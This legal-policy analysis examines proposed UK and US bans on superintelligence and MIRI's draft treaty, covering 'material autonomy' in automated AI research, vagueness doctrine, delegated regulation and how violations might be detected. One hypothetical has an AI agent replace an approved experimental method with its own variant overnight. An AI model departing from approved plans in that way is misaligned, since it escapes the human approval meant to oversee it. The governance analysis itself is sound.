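- designing, optimising, testing or making specialised hardware and computing infrastructure intended mainly for AI.

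An AI laboratory does little besides AI research, so whether its work is lawful depends almost entirely on the meaning of "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no natural person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage" of the work's direction or design.

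Because the test requires both, human approval defeats the charge. A system that thinks of the question, designs the experiment, writes the code and recommends the next step still lacks material autonomy if somebody approves each stage before it starts. But the draft does not define a stage. A three-month training run could be one stage, or twelve if the team reviews it every week. This ambiguity is a problem because the law must give fair notice of what is criminal.

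The offence does not quite fit the definition. Section 14 punishes people who intentionally engage in activities "falling within the description of" an accelerant, but section 6 defines an accelerant as a technological or scientific objective, so a court would have to guess which activities Parliament meant to cover. Suppose one company spends a year trying to build an autonomous researcher and fails, while another downloads one that works and leaves it running. If the offence covers activities aimed at the objective, the first company is clearly guilty, but the second can argue that it only used what somebody else had enabled. If the offence covers the listed kinds of work, the second company is guilty and the first may not be. The drafters presumably want to catch both, and could do so by separately prohibiting work towards an autonomous researcher and the use of one.

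Some of the section's cross-references are also wrong. Subsection (3), which defines material autonomy, applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", and subsection (5) sets the parliamentary procedure for regulations under subsection (5). A simple explanation is that the duty to list automated AI research was misplaced as paragraph (c) of the definition in subsection (1), where it makes no sense. If it were its own subsection, like the matching duty in section 5, the later subsections would each be numbered one higher and all the section's cross-references would be correct. This does not explain why sections 18 and 25 cite section 14(1), which does not exist because section 14 has no subsections.

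Judges can correct slips like these. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that a court may add or replace words in a statute when it is sure what Parliament meant to enact. But Lord Nicholls noted that criminal legislation may call for a stricter reading, and section 18 contains the penalty for the offence. ControlAI may have fixed the numbering before Sobel presented the bill in September. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq quote the September wording only for the definition of superintelligence, so they don't show whether the numbering changed.

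Even with correct numbering, section 14 would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for making them, as with the precursor skills.

### Five uses of AI in research

The table applies the test of material autonomy to five practices.

| Practice | Does the AI influence designs or methods? | Has a person approved each stage? | Material autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
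| Code completion, where a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Automatic tuning of training settings | Yes | Yes, if the whole search is one stage | Probably not |
| An agent that runs experiments a person has approved | Somewhat | Yes, until the agent changes the plan | No, until then |
| An agent that chooses its own research questions | Yes | Only if it must ask first | Yes, unless it must ask |
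| AI-assisted chip design | Yes | Usually, before manufacture | Probably not |

Developers used programs to tune training settings before today's language models existed. Such a program does many short training runs with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and keeps the settings that worked best. A program that goes through a fixed list probably isn't an AI system under section 2, because it does not adapt. Better programs use earlier results to pick the next settings, and nobody approves each pick. The natural reading is that whoever set the limits of the search approved all of it in advance.

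That reading gets harder to defend as the search gets wider. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network design others. It tried 12,800 designs on 800 chips. People had chosen the building blocks, but nobody approved the designs one by one. Section 6 explicitly mentions architectures, so the experiment is uncomfortably close to what the section describes, although it would be absurd to prosecute somebody for repeating it today.

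An approved experiment can become hard to classify when something goes wrong and the agent changes the plan. For example, a researcher might approve a comparison of three training methods on a small model. Overnight, one method keeps crashing, so the agent replaces it with its own variant and continues. This might be ordinary debugging or a new material stage. A cautious company would make the agent stop and wait until morning. It would lose a night's work, but ensuring such pauses is arguably the purpose of the law.

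An agent that chooses its own questions is the clearest target of section 14, but a company could make it lawful by having a person approve the same questions the agent would have chosen anyway.

Chip design is on the list because better chips also make AI cheaper to train. Since 2020, Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the parts of its AI chips. Engineers set goals, such as keeping the wiring short, and the system works out a layout. Nobody can approve a layout before it exists, so the sensible reading is that approval must come before the chip is manufactured. The same item covers optimising "compute infrastructure", which a program does when it adjusts the cooling in an AI data centre every few minutes without any approval. A court would probably decide that adjusting the cooling is not AI research, but the phrase that introduces the list, "including, in particular",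 suggests that everything on it counts.

### What the laboratories' figures would prove

If the draft were in force and Anthropic did its research in Britain, a prosecutor would certainly want to use the 26% figure, since it is the company's own. The figure covers work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. It shows that Claude does most of that work and comes close to proving that Claude materially influences methods, which is half of the test.

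The figure is little evidence about the other half. "Supervision" could mean that a researcher approves every stage beforehand or that somebody reads a summary afterwards, and only the first is a defence. The figure is also an average over many projects, while a court must decide whether particular people broke the law in a particular project. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so defence lawyers could question whether Claude had rated Claude's work correctly. The figure would be a good reason to examine the company's records, but a conviction would depend on what those records showed.

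OpenAI's workload figures are even weaker evidence of autonomy, because six days' worth of agent work might consist entirely of running tests that a person had specified. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, the company announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. Neither statement settles whether the work is autonomous, though OpenAI's lawyers would quote both. A task lasting several days may contain several material stages, and people can set priorities without approving each stage.

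OpenAI's plans could cause it more legal trouble than its measurements. In the same announcement, it set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If section 14 punishes work towards an objective, a published target with a date would be among the best evidence a prosecutor could have. OpenAI would answer that a person will approve each stage of the automated researcher's work, so its objective is not the prohibited one. The prosecution would then need internal plans showing how much human approval the company intended to keep.

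These figures would matter more under the American bill, which bans systems with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, whether or not anybody approves the work. As the arithmetic above shows, a 26% share does not prove that a system greatly accelerates research. But the company titled its announcement *Research acceleration*, which makes it harder to argue that its systems fall short of that standard.

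### MIRI's restrictions on research

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research by subject, whether a human or a machine does it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article VIII covers research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It includes research on training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need. It also covers research on training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and ways of making them.

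The two drafts can lead to opposite results. Suppose three people with a whiteboard find a way to train a leading model with a hundredth of the compute. MIRI's agreement would prohibit their work. Section 14 would not, because no AI took part, although a prosecutor might charge them with recklessly facilitating superintelligence. Now suppose a hospital lets an AI agent redesign its scan-reading software without asking anyone. MIRI's agreement expressly permits research on medical diagnosis and other narrow applications, but section 14 has no such exception, so the hospital's engineers might go to prison.

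MIRI's approach fits the danger better. A training method that needs less compute erodes the safety margin in a compute cap whoever invents it, while software that reads scans poses no threat of taking over the country. But MIRI's approach requires someone to judge what a piece of research will lead to, whereas a rule about approval depends on a question of fact. The transformer came from work on machine translation, and few people in 2017 would have called it a step towards superintelligence.

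The agreement leaves these judgements to a division of its technical body, with staff from each member country. The division would classify sensitive research as either controlled, which it would review and monitor, or prohibited, which no member could carry out or allow. Each country would also need a domestic agency to enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, because research can leave much less physical evidence than a training run. They also want to offer researchers other work. One precedent MIRI cites is the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War.

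Combining the two drafts would make sense. A national law could require approval only for automated research on general-purpose systems above some size. This would exempt the hospital and still cover the laboratories.

### Approval as a formality

A researcher can approve 40 proposals in a morning without reading any of them. OpenAI's workload figures show how quickly this could become normal. Someone who spends an eight-hour day reviewing 48 hours' worth of agent work has ten minutes for each hour's worth, down from two hours at the start of the year. The researcher could also ask another AI to summarise the proposals. Section 6 would allow this as long as a natural person, with or without relevant expertise, gave the final approval.

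Most of the answer is already in section 5 of the draft, which disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines independence. Section 6 has no equivalent. If the drafters added those words to section 6, a prosecutor could show that somebody had approved a 90-page plan in four seconds and ask the jury to ignore the approval. British data protection law uses a similar idea in its rules on automated decisions about people, which depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

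Approval also limits the speed of the loop, which has some value even when reviewers miss things. If a proper review takes four hours, one reviewer can approve two stages a day, however fast the agents become. The company could hire more reviewers, but qualified people are scarce and take years to train. A rule that requires a named and qualified approver, and caps how much one person may approve, would probably slow automated research more than the present wording does.

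For the largest projects, the approver could come from outside the company. Anyone who wants to experiment on animals in Britain must first get a project licence from the Home Office that describes the programme of work. ControlAI's draft also gives its powers to the Home Office. An official could approve an AI laboratory's research programme and require the laboratory to seek further approval before its agents went beyond it, since the official could not review every experiment.

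### Records that stay inside the company

Research happens on private computers, and outsiders may not learn of it for a long time. Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some models may never reach the public. A laboratory could let its agents run unsupervised for months, and the only sign visible to outsiders would be a better product later.

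Supporters of the ban can reply that automated research leaves unusually good records. A human researcher may have ideas without writing them down, but an agent's instructions, code and results all pass through computers that can log them. Companies need these logs anyway to find out why experiments fail.

But the draft does not require anyone to keep approval logs. Its duties to keep records and file returns concern compute, and its rules on precautions concern precursor skills. Section 19 makes it an offence to destroy or conceal information, but only information that those two parts require. A laboratory that routinely deleted its approval logs would not break section 19, although the Home Secretary could order it to keep them once she had a reason to. The laboratory would also be hard to convict, because the prosecution must prove that nobody approved the work.

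The draft should require laboratories to record who approved each stage, when, and what they saw. If there is no record, the law could require the defence to produce some evidence of approval. That seems fair, since the company knows far more about its approvals than the police do. The AI Security Institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks of its letter, covering the transparency of automated research among other things. These standards could supply a format for the records, but because they are voluntary, they will not help much with a company that has something to hide.

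### Research and free speech

Scientists work by writing and talking, and computer code is text, so critics can argue that a ban on research is a ban on speech. American courts have partly agreed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

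Section 14 looks fairly safe on that reasoning, because it stops people from having machines do research without approval but leaves them free to write about the subject or argue for it. In Britain the relevant right is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions that the law sets out clearly and that are necessary for purposes such as national security.

Section 7 is riskier, because publishing a paper can facilitate superintelligence. ControlAI's draft includes an exception for protected expression in its definition of manipulation, but not in Section 7. A complete exception would go too far, because publishing a working method for building superintelligence is itself dangerous. The offence could instead cover publication only when the author knows that the details would give substantial practical help.

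MIRI's agreement has a much bigger problem in the United States, because it would forbid members to share or encourage prohibited research, or to permit it within their borders. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects even advocacy of lawbreaking unless it is directed at inciting imminent lawless action and likely to succeed, so Congress could not simply ban encouragement. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, because in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights.

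As a precedent for restricting sharing, MIRI cites the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government relied on that doctrine in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The case is a weak precedent because the government dropped it after a newspaper printed similar information, before any appeals court had ruled on the order.

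*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a stronger precedent. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but stressed that people could still advocate for the groups independently. An American law could similarly prohibit carrying out the research and passing detailed methods to people doing it, while leaving general discussion and advocacy alone. Open publication would remain the hardest case. The order against *The Progressive* lasted about six months, but a training method posted online could spread around the world within hours.

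## Vagueness and the criminal law

A court can refuse to apply a ban on AI research because it restricts speech or because its wording is too vague. Rules against vague criminal laws give people a fair chance to find out what the law forbids, and they stop police and prosecutors from deciding for themselves what counts as an offence. Both protections matter for a ban on superintelligence. The term has no settled meaning, and because so few companies could break the ban, a hostile government could easily use it to target one of them.

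### The American test

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal law breaks this rule if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun illegally, which usually carried a maximum sentence of 10 years. He got 15 years under a law that raised the sentence for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The law's definition of that term included any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors counted an old conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as one of the three.

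To apply those words, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough. The court thought uncertainty about either the estimate or the threshold might be tolerable alone, but the two together made the result a guess. It had decided four earlier cases on the clause since 2007 without finding a test that also worked in the next case.

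The American sponsors' comparison with humans has the same weakness. A judge would have to decide how to measure the performance of people and machines, and then how many domains were enough. Prosecutors could not save the definition by describing a system that is better than every expert at everything, because the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected the view that a few clear cases make a vague law valid. The court pointed to an old law against unreasonable grocery prices, which it had struck down even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it held that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague for others. These rulings are hard to reconcile, and a company whose system was close to the definition's threshold would have a much better chance of winning a vagueness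 challenge than one whose system was far beyond it.

A recklessness offence would be easier for prosecutors to defend against a vagueness challenge. The justices in *Johnson* did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion, and a jury would be looking at a real training run. But the risk is that the run will produce a kind of system nobody has ever seen, so the jurors would still have to imagine part of what they were judging, and a defence lawyer would certainly point this out.

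Congress cannot avoid the rule just by calling a penalty civil. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the court struck down a very similar clause in deportation law, and four of the five justices in the majority stressed how severe deportation is. The "corporate death penalty" that Sanders and Casar propose is also severe, so a company facing it would probably raise the same objection.

### The British test

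English lawyers call their version of this idea legal certainty. The leading case is *Regina v Rimmington; Regina v Goldstein*, which the House of Lords decided in 2005. Anthony Rimmington had allegedly posted racially offensive letters to hundreds of people. Harry Goldstein had posted some salt to a friend as a joke, and when it leaked, a postal worker mistook it for anthrax. Prosecutors charged both men with public nuisance, an old offence that judges had developed without an Act of Parliament.

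According to the case digest *Common Law*, Lord Bingham held that nobody should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough to show them beforehand what it forbids. Public nuisance met this test because it had a settled core, which was that the harm must fall on the public or a section of it. The judges ruled that the allegations against Rimmington, who had not yet stood trial, did not amount to the offence, because hundreds of separate letters did not add up to a public harm. They quashed Goldstein's conviction because he had meant to affect only his friend. The offence was certain enough to survive only because the court refused to extend it to cases like these.

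Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires much the same. In a brief to the European Court of Human Rights, ECBA (2025), an association of European defence lawyers, summarised the test as whether people can learn from the law's wording what would make them liable, if necessary with the help of court decisions and legal advice.

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament that fails this test. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret such an Act compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. If they cannot, a senior court may declare it incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it.

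In practice, courts tolerate a good deal of vagueness. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of manslaughter by gross negligence argued that nobody could know in advance which mistakes a jury would call gross. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, even though the maximum sentence is life, and the House of Lords adopted its reasoning the following year. The Strasbourg court was stricter in *Hashman and Harrup v United Kingdom* (1999). It held that an English court's order to be of good behaviour gave two people who had disrupted a fox hunt too little idea of what to avoid. Section 3 of ControlAI's draft is probably closer to the manslaughter offence than to the good behaviour order, because it describes a system's effect on named institutions.

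ControlAI's draft is weaker on arbitrary enforcement. In England a private person can normally start a prosecution. For terrorism offences such as preparing an attack, Parliament requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, but the draft has no such requirement. A rival company or an angry investor could therefore prosecute a laboratory for a crime that carries life imprisonment. The Director could take over the case and stop it, but a consent rule would prevent it from starting without the Director's approval.

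### Why vague laws often survive

Courts often narrow a vague law instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered a law against schemes to deprive others of "honest services", which prosecutors had used against Enron's former chief executive. The Court limited the law to schemes involving bribes or kickbacks.

British courts also read ambiguous offences narrowly. *R v McCafferty and others* (2026), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned six animal-rights protesters who blocked a private road to a dairy in 2022. Prosecutors charged them with statutory public nuisance, which covers obstructing a "right" that the public at large may exercise. The protesters' lawyers conceded that permission to use private land could be such a right, but the court rejected the concession and ruled for the protesters. It held that if an offence punishable with prison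 can reasonably be read in two ways, judges should choose the narrower reading.

Under that rule, if section 3 of ControlAI's draft can reasonably be read as covering only systems able to defeat all four authorities, a court should read it that way, even if the wider reading is more natural. Ambiguity would therefore hurt supporters of the ban more than developers, because the likely result is a much narrower offence. The courts would also take a long time to settle the question, as they did for the protesters, who waited almost four years for an answer.

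A mental element makes vague wording less unfair, because someone who knows exactly what they are doing is less likely to be surprised by a prosecution. It helps less with ControlAI's recklessness offence, which can apply to a developer who never thought about the risk.

Courts also expect more from professionals. France convicted Michel Cantoni, who ran a supermarket there, of selling medicines without a pharmacist's licence because the shop sold products such as vitamin C. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found the definition of a medicine clear enough, partly because people in business can take legal advice. *Statutory Clarity*, a chapter in an American legal treatise, quotes an English judge who compared such defendants to skaters on thin ice, who can hardly expect a sign marking the exact spot where they will fall in.

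This reasoning fits OpenAI, which can easily afford lawyers, much better than it fits a student who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Lawyers advising on medicines can also study past cases, but no court has ever decided whether a machine outperforms humanity, so lawyers would have little to base their advice on.

Regulations can supply detail that a statute leaves out. A statute might forbid "dangerous improvements" in hacking and let officials publish the exact tests. Developers would then have fair notice if the regulations were published before the offence took effect.

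### Drugs that resemble other drugs

American drug law relies heavily on lists of controlled drugs. Officials publish proposed changes and invite comments before updating the lists, a process the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). A chemist could once alter a listed molecule slightly and sell the result legally until officials added it to a list. In 1986 Congress closed this gap with a law on analogues, which are substances whose chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug. If the seller intends people to consume an analogue, courts treat it as a listed drug.

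Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. According to the opinion on FindLaw, he often labelled them with language from the statute. Some labels described the contents as "not for human consumption", and others listed controlled drugs and analogues that the packet supposedly did not contain.

The justices held that prosecutors must prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show either that he knew the law controlled it, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law. The court sent the case back because the jury had not heard this. It also rejected his argument that the law would otherwise be too vague, partly because a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness.

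Chief Justice Roberts was less comfortable with convicting people who know what a substance is but not that it is controlled. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which the law controls only hydrocodone. AI developers could be in the same position, since a company may know all of its model's test scores without knowing that those scores make it a superintelligence.

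Courts have usually upheld the phrase "substantially similar" against vagueness challenges. But in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague as applied to the stimulant alphaethyltryptamine, because expert chemists could not agree whether its structure was similar enough to that of a listed drug. AI researchers disagree at least as much about what counts as general intelligence.

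Legislators could not copy this method for superintelligence, because there is no listed superintelligence to compare models with. The method could work for precursors, though. A regulator might list a particular model as dangerous because of its hacking ability, and the same duties would apply to any model with substantially similar results on the same tests. Experts would argue about whether the scores were similar, rather than the molecules. A company could not avoid the duties by renaming its model or changing its architecture.

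### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad definition with exact lists. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Three schedules name chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. They range from sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, to phosgene, which factories use in bulk to make plastics.

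A chemical can be an illegal weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention even if the treaty's schedules don't list it. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that no schedule named. The treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon still covered the attack, so the omission left inspectors with an incomplete list but gave attackers no loophole. The member countries added Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019.

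Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 already uses this broad definition in a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A ban on superintelligence with an equally broad definition would therefore have a precedent. *Bond*, the door-handle case, showed the drawback of such breadth. The central issue there was how to interpret the American version of this definition.

The definition works largely because it depends on purpose. A tank of chlorine counts as a weapon if its owner is planning an attack with it, but not if a waterworks uses it to treat water. ControlAI's draft cannot use a purpose test, because it is based on the premise that superintelligence would be dangerous whatever its owner wanted. But it could copy the division between a broad ban and detailed schedules. The schedules would set out what ordinary developers must report and test, and the ban would cover serious dangers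 the schedules missed.

### Fourteen days

British law lets licensed scientists study human embryos for up to 14 days. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984. People disagreed deeply about when an embryo acquires moral status, and the committee thought a precise limit was necessary to calm public anxiety. The first sign of the body's layout, a faint line called the primitive streak, appears around day 14. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids research after the streak appears, and treats the streak as present after 14 days at the latest. A scientist who goes past the limit faces up to 10 years in prison.

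The 14-day rule on embryo research let people with incompatible moral views share a law, because they could all understand a limit set in days. It barely limited research for 25 years, since nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days. Researchers have wanted more time since then, and Britain's fertility regulator has backed a limit of 28 days.

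New technology also created cases that the definitions did not clearly cover. The 1990 Act originally described an embryo as one in which fertilisation was complete, but cloning can create an embryo without fertilisation. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords read the definition broadly enough to include cloned embryos. Scientists can now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and it is unclear how the Act's 14-day limit should apply to them.

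A cap on training compute is the closest AI equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. People who disagree about superintelligence can still follow the same limit. But developers regularly find ways to train a better model with the same compute, whereas the stage an embryo can reach in 14 days is fixed. Legislators who choose a bright line for AI should therefore expect to revise it often, even though Parliament has not changed the embryo limit since 1990.

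### Five phrases

The table applies the tests to four phrases from the bills and their supporting documents, and to the possible verdict of a representative panel. The numbers in the redrafts are only examples.

| Phrase | Notice problem | Likely defence | Possible redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed human cognitive performance" (US summary) | It does not specify which humans, which tasks or how to measure them | "Specialists still beat our model in several fields" | "outperforms the leading specialists in at least 18 of the 20 fields in the schedule, on tests published in advance" |
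| "render ineffective relevant human authorities" (ControlAI) | It sets no minimum scale or duration | "It could evade the police, but it could not defeat the armed forces" | "could prevent the Government from performing its essential functions across a substantial part of the country for seven days, whether or not a person directs the system" |
| "material improvement" (ControlAI) | It has no baseline, and experts may disagree | "Our expert considered the gain trivial" | "succeeds at least 20 percentage points more often than the reference system, over 100 attempts each at the prescribed tests" |
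| "material autonomy" (ControlAI) | It depends on an undefined "stage" of research | "One approval covered the whole project" | "a new stage begins when the system departs from the approved plan, or after seven days if that is sooner" |
| A panel's verdict | Nobody can read the verdict before the vote | "We could not know how 100 strangers would vote" | "applies only to conduct more than 28 days after the panel publishes its finding and reasons" |

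"Match or exceed" is the most likely of the five to fail in an American court, because it leaves unclear both how to measure a system's ability and how much ability is enough. The later wording, "exceeds" humans "across most domains", has the same two problems. The redraft would fix them, but it would not cover a system with 17 superhuman skills, so it needs an outcome test as well.

A court can uphold a vague law but read it so narrowly that it becomes ineffective. British judges would not strike down the phrase "material autonomy", for example, but if they had to decide whether a three-month project was one stage or twelve, they could well choose one, since that reading is better for the defendant. A researcher could then lawfully approve a plan in January and leave the agents alone until April.

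"Material improvement" is less completely defined for the offences in sections 7 and 8, which carry life imprisonment, than for section 13, which deals with precautions and carries a fine. Section 13 defines "material" by what an expert evaluator would think, but only "for the purposes of this section". Sections 7 and 8 rely on section 5 for the definition, and it covers the skills but not what makes an improvement material.

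The numbers in the redraft also need to be large enough to exclude luck. If two systems are equally good and each succeeds half the time, the standard error of the difference over 100 attempts each is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

A 20-point gap is almost three times that, and the newer system would show a gap that large by chance well under 1% of the time.

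### Precise rules and broad standards

Precise rules make clear what is prohibited, but this also makes it easier for dishonest people to find ways around them. US federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to knock the trigger against the shooter's finger repeatedly, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, the government reclassified them as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down the reclassification because the trigger still moved for every shot.

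A broad standard such as "a weapon that fires about as fast as a machine gun" would have covered bump stocks, but broad standards also deter lawful work. Suppose, for example, that courts on average draw the line at a score of 100 on some test, with a standard deviation of 10. A company that will accept only a 1% risk of crossing the line must stop at about 77 (100 − 2.33 × 10). If a clearer rule cut the standard deviation to 2, the company could go up to about 95. The broader wording therefore deters the company from work scoring between 77 and 95, which would probably be legal.

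Any supporters of a ban who welcome that extra margin should lower the threshold openly, because vagueness mostly restrains cautious companies. The companies it is most important to stop are those willing to accept a 50% risk of prosecution, and they would go right up to 100 under either rule.

Banking law combines the two approaches. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people used to avoid the report by making several deposits of $9,000. Congress kept the exact figure and made it a separate crime to split up transactions to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise keep an exact compute threshold and forbid anyone to divide or arrange training to stay under it. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, so a company that trained a small model for other reasons would not be guilty. The same offence could cover a company that built ten 19-megawatt data centres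 to avoid a 20-megawatt limit.

### Who may write the details

Legislatures cannot revise an AI ban's test scores every few months, so someone else must set many of its details. Britain's Parliament can delegate almost anything. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, for example, the Home Secretary can ban an organisation by an order that both Houses approve, and membership then carries up to 14 years in prison.

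Parliament has sometimes limited ministers' power to create serious offences. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 gave ministers broad powers to amend the law after Brexit, but did not let them use its main power to create offences with sentences of more than two years. Section 6 of ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary add new precursor accelerants, and intentionally pursuing one would carry up to life imprisonment. Cheaper AI chips would make superintelligence more feasible and might well qualify, so a minister could make ordinary chip design a crime with the same maximum sentence as preparing a terrorist attack.

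The drafters apparently meant such additions to need a vote in both Houses, but the numbering error in section 6 attaches that requirement to the wrong subsection. On a literal reading, the new offence would fall under section 39, the draft's default rule, and become law unless one House voted against it. A court might correct the mistake, but nobody should have to rely on that when the penalty is life imprisonment.

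British courts can quash ministers' regulations but not Acts of Parliament, so detailed definitions set by regulation would be the easiest part of an AI ban to overturn. In 2023 the Home Secretary used regulations to define "serious disruption" by protesters as anything "more than minor". The campaign group Liberty challenged the regulations, and in 2025 the Court of Appeal agreed that they were unlawful, because Parliament had written "serious" and a minister could not redefine it as something so slight. If regulations under an AI ban defined "material improvement" to include every measurable gain, a developer could bring a similar case.

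In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is not demanding. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court let Congress punish breaches of rules that an agency had written, because Congress itself had set the penalty. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug. Congress had required him to find an imminent danger to public safety and to consider the drug's history of abuse and risk to public health, and the ban would expire unless he completed the ordinary procedure. The court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance in criminal laws than in others, but thought these limits were enough either way.

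The department's power to adjust the American bill's compute threshold every year would probably survive a legal challenge if Congress listed what the department must consider, such as improvements in training methods. The definition of superintelligence needs more care, because American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A rule explaining what "exceeds" means might therefore not bind a judge. Congress should state expressly that the department may define the term, and within what limits.

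A representative panel of private citizens whose vote created a crime would also invite a constitutional objection in the United States. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court refused to let private mine owners set binding rules for their industry. An American version would be safer if the panel only advised and a government official appointed by the president and Senate made the final decision under criteria written by Congress. In Britain, Parliament could give the panel the power directly, but a minister would then have no say over what could become an offence carrying a life sentence.

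## Detection, inspection and punishment

Even a precise ban fails if nobody notices a violation in time. Suppose ControlAI's draft is in force and Summit, the imaginary company that planned to build superintelligence, has removed the word from its website and continued in secret. It now claims to make logistics software and rents 5,000 AI chips in a data centre near Leeds, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. The draft offers several ways to discover and stop the project, and each requires different evidence.

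| Step in the British draft | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Report by a compute provider (section 12) | The provider knows or suspects that someone is using its chips in connection with an offence |
| Whistleblower's report (section 24) | Good faith, plus reasonable steps to prevent the breach, if the person wants immunity |
| Challenge inspection (section 25) | Reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, or no suspicion at all at premises under monitoring duties |
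| Preservation notice (section 27) | The Home Secretary reasonably considers that the material may be relevant |
| Suspension notice (section 26) | Reasonable belief in an actual or likely breach, and in a material risk of contributing to superintelligence |
| Emergency direction (section 29) | Reasonable belief that a precursor skill is at or near a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary |
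| Conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Forfeiture and destruction (section 17) | A conviction |

### The first report

Summit's cloud provider would probably be the first to notice something. Cloud companies do not normally read their customers' data, but they know how many chips each customer uses and how much traffic passes between those chips. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so the traffic could reveal a large training run, though not what the model was for. The Home Secretary must publish guidance on suspicious signs, and an obvious one is a logistics firm training the kind of model that a leading AI laboratory would train.

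A provider that ignores its suspicions risks a civil penalty, while an unnecessary report does it little harm, so some will report almost anything. British banks and other firms already send the authorities more than 800,000 reports of suspected money laundering a year. AI reports would be much rarer, because few companies run large clusters. More seriously, the draft does not forbid tipping off the customer, which is a crime under money-laundering law. Summit's landlord could ask Summit for an explanation before telling the Home Office.

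The best evidence would come from Summit's own staff. Section 24 requires anonymous channels to the police, criminal penalties for retaliation and immunity from prosecution. But the immunity protects only people who took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, and a junior engineer may have had no power to do so. It also covers only prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, and the ban on developing superintelligence is in Part 2. A court would probably extend the immunity to Part 2, but an engineer who faces a possible life sentence should not have to rely on that.

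The draft offers whistleblowers no reward either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Scher and colleagues considered payments for their international agreement but worried that governments would see this as paying citizens to betray their country. That objection does not apply to an engineer who reports a British company to the British police.

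### Inspecting a model

Inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable time without a court warrant, copy records and demand explanations. They would not need to suspect an offence where the compute-reporting duties apply. Section 25 extends this exemption to anyone with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but section 13 contains only precautions. Unless the regulations added such obligations, inspectors would need reasonable grounds to suspect Summit of an offence. A rumour would not be enough, but the landlord's report of an unexplained training run might be.

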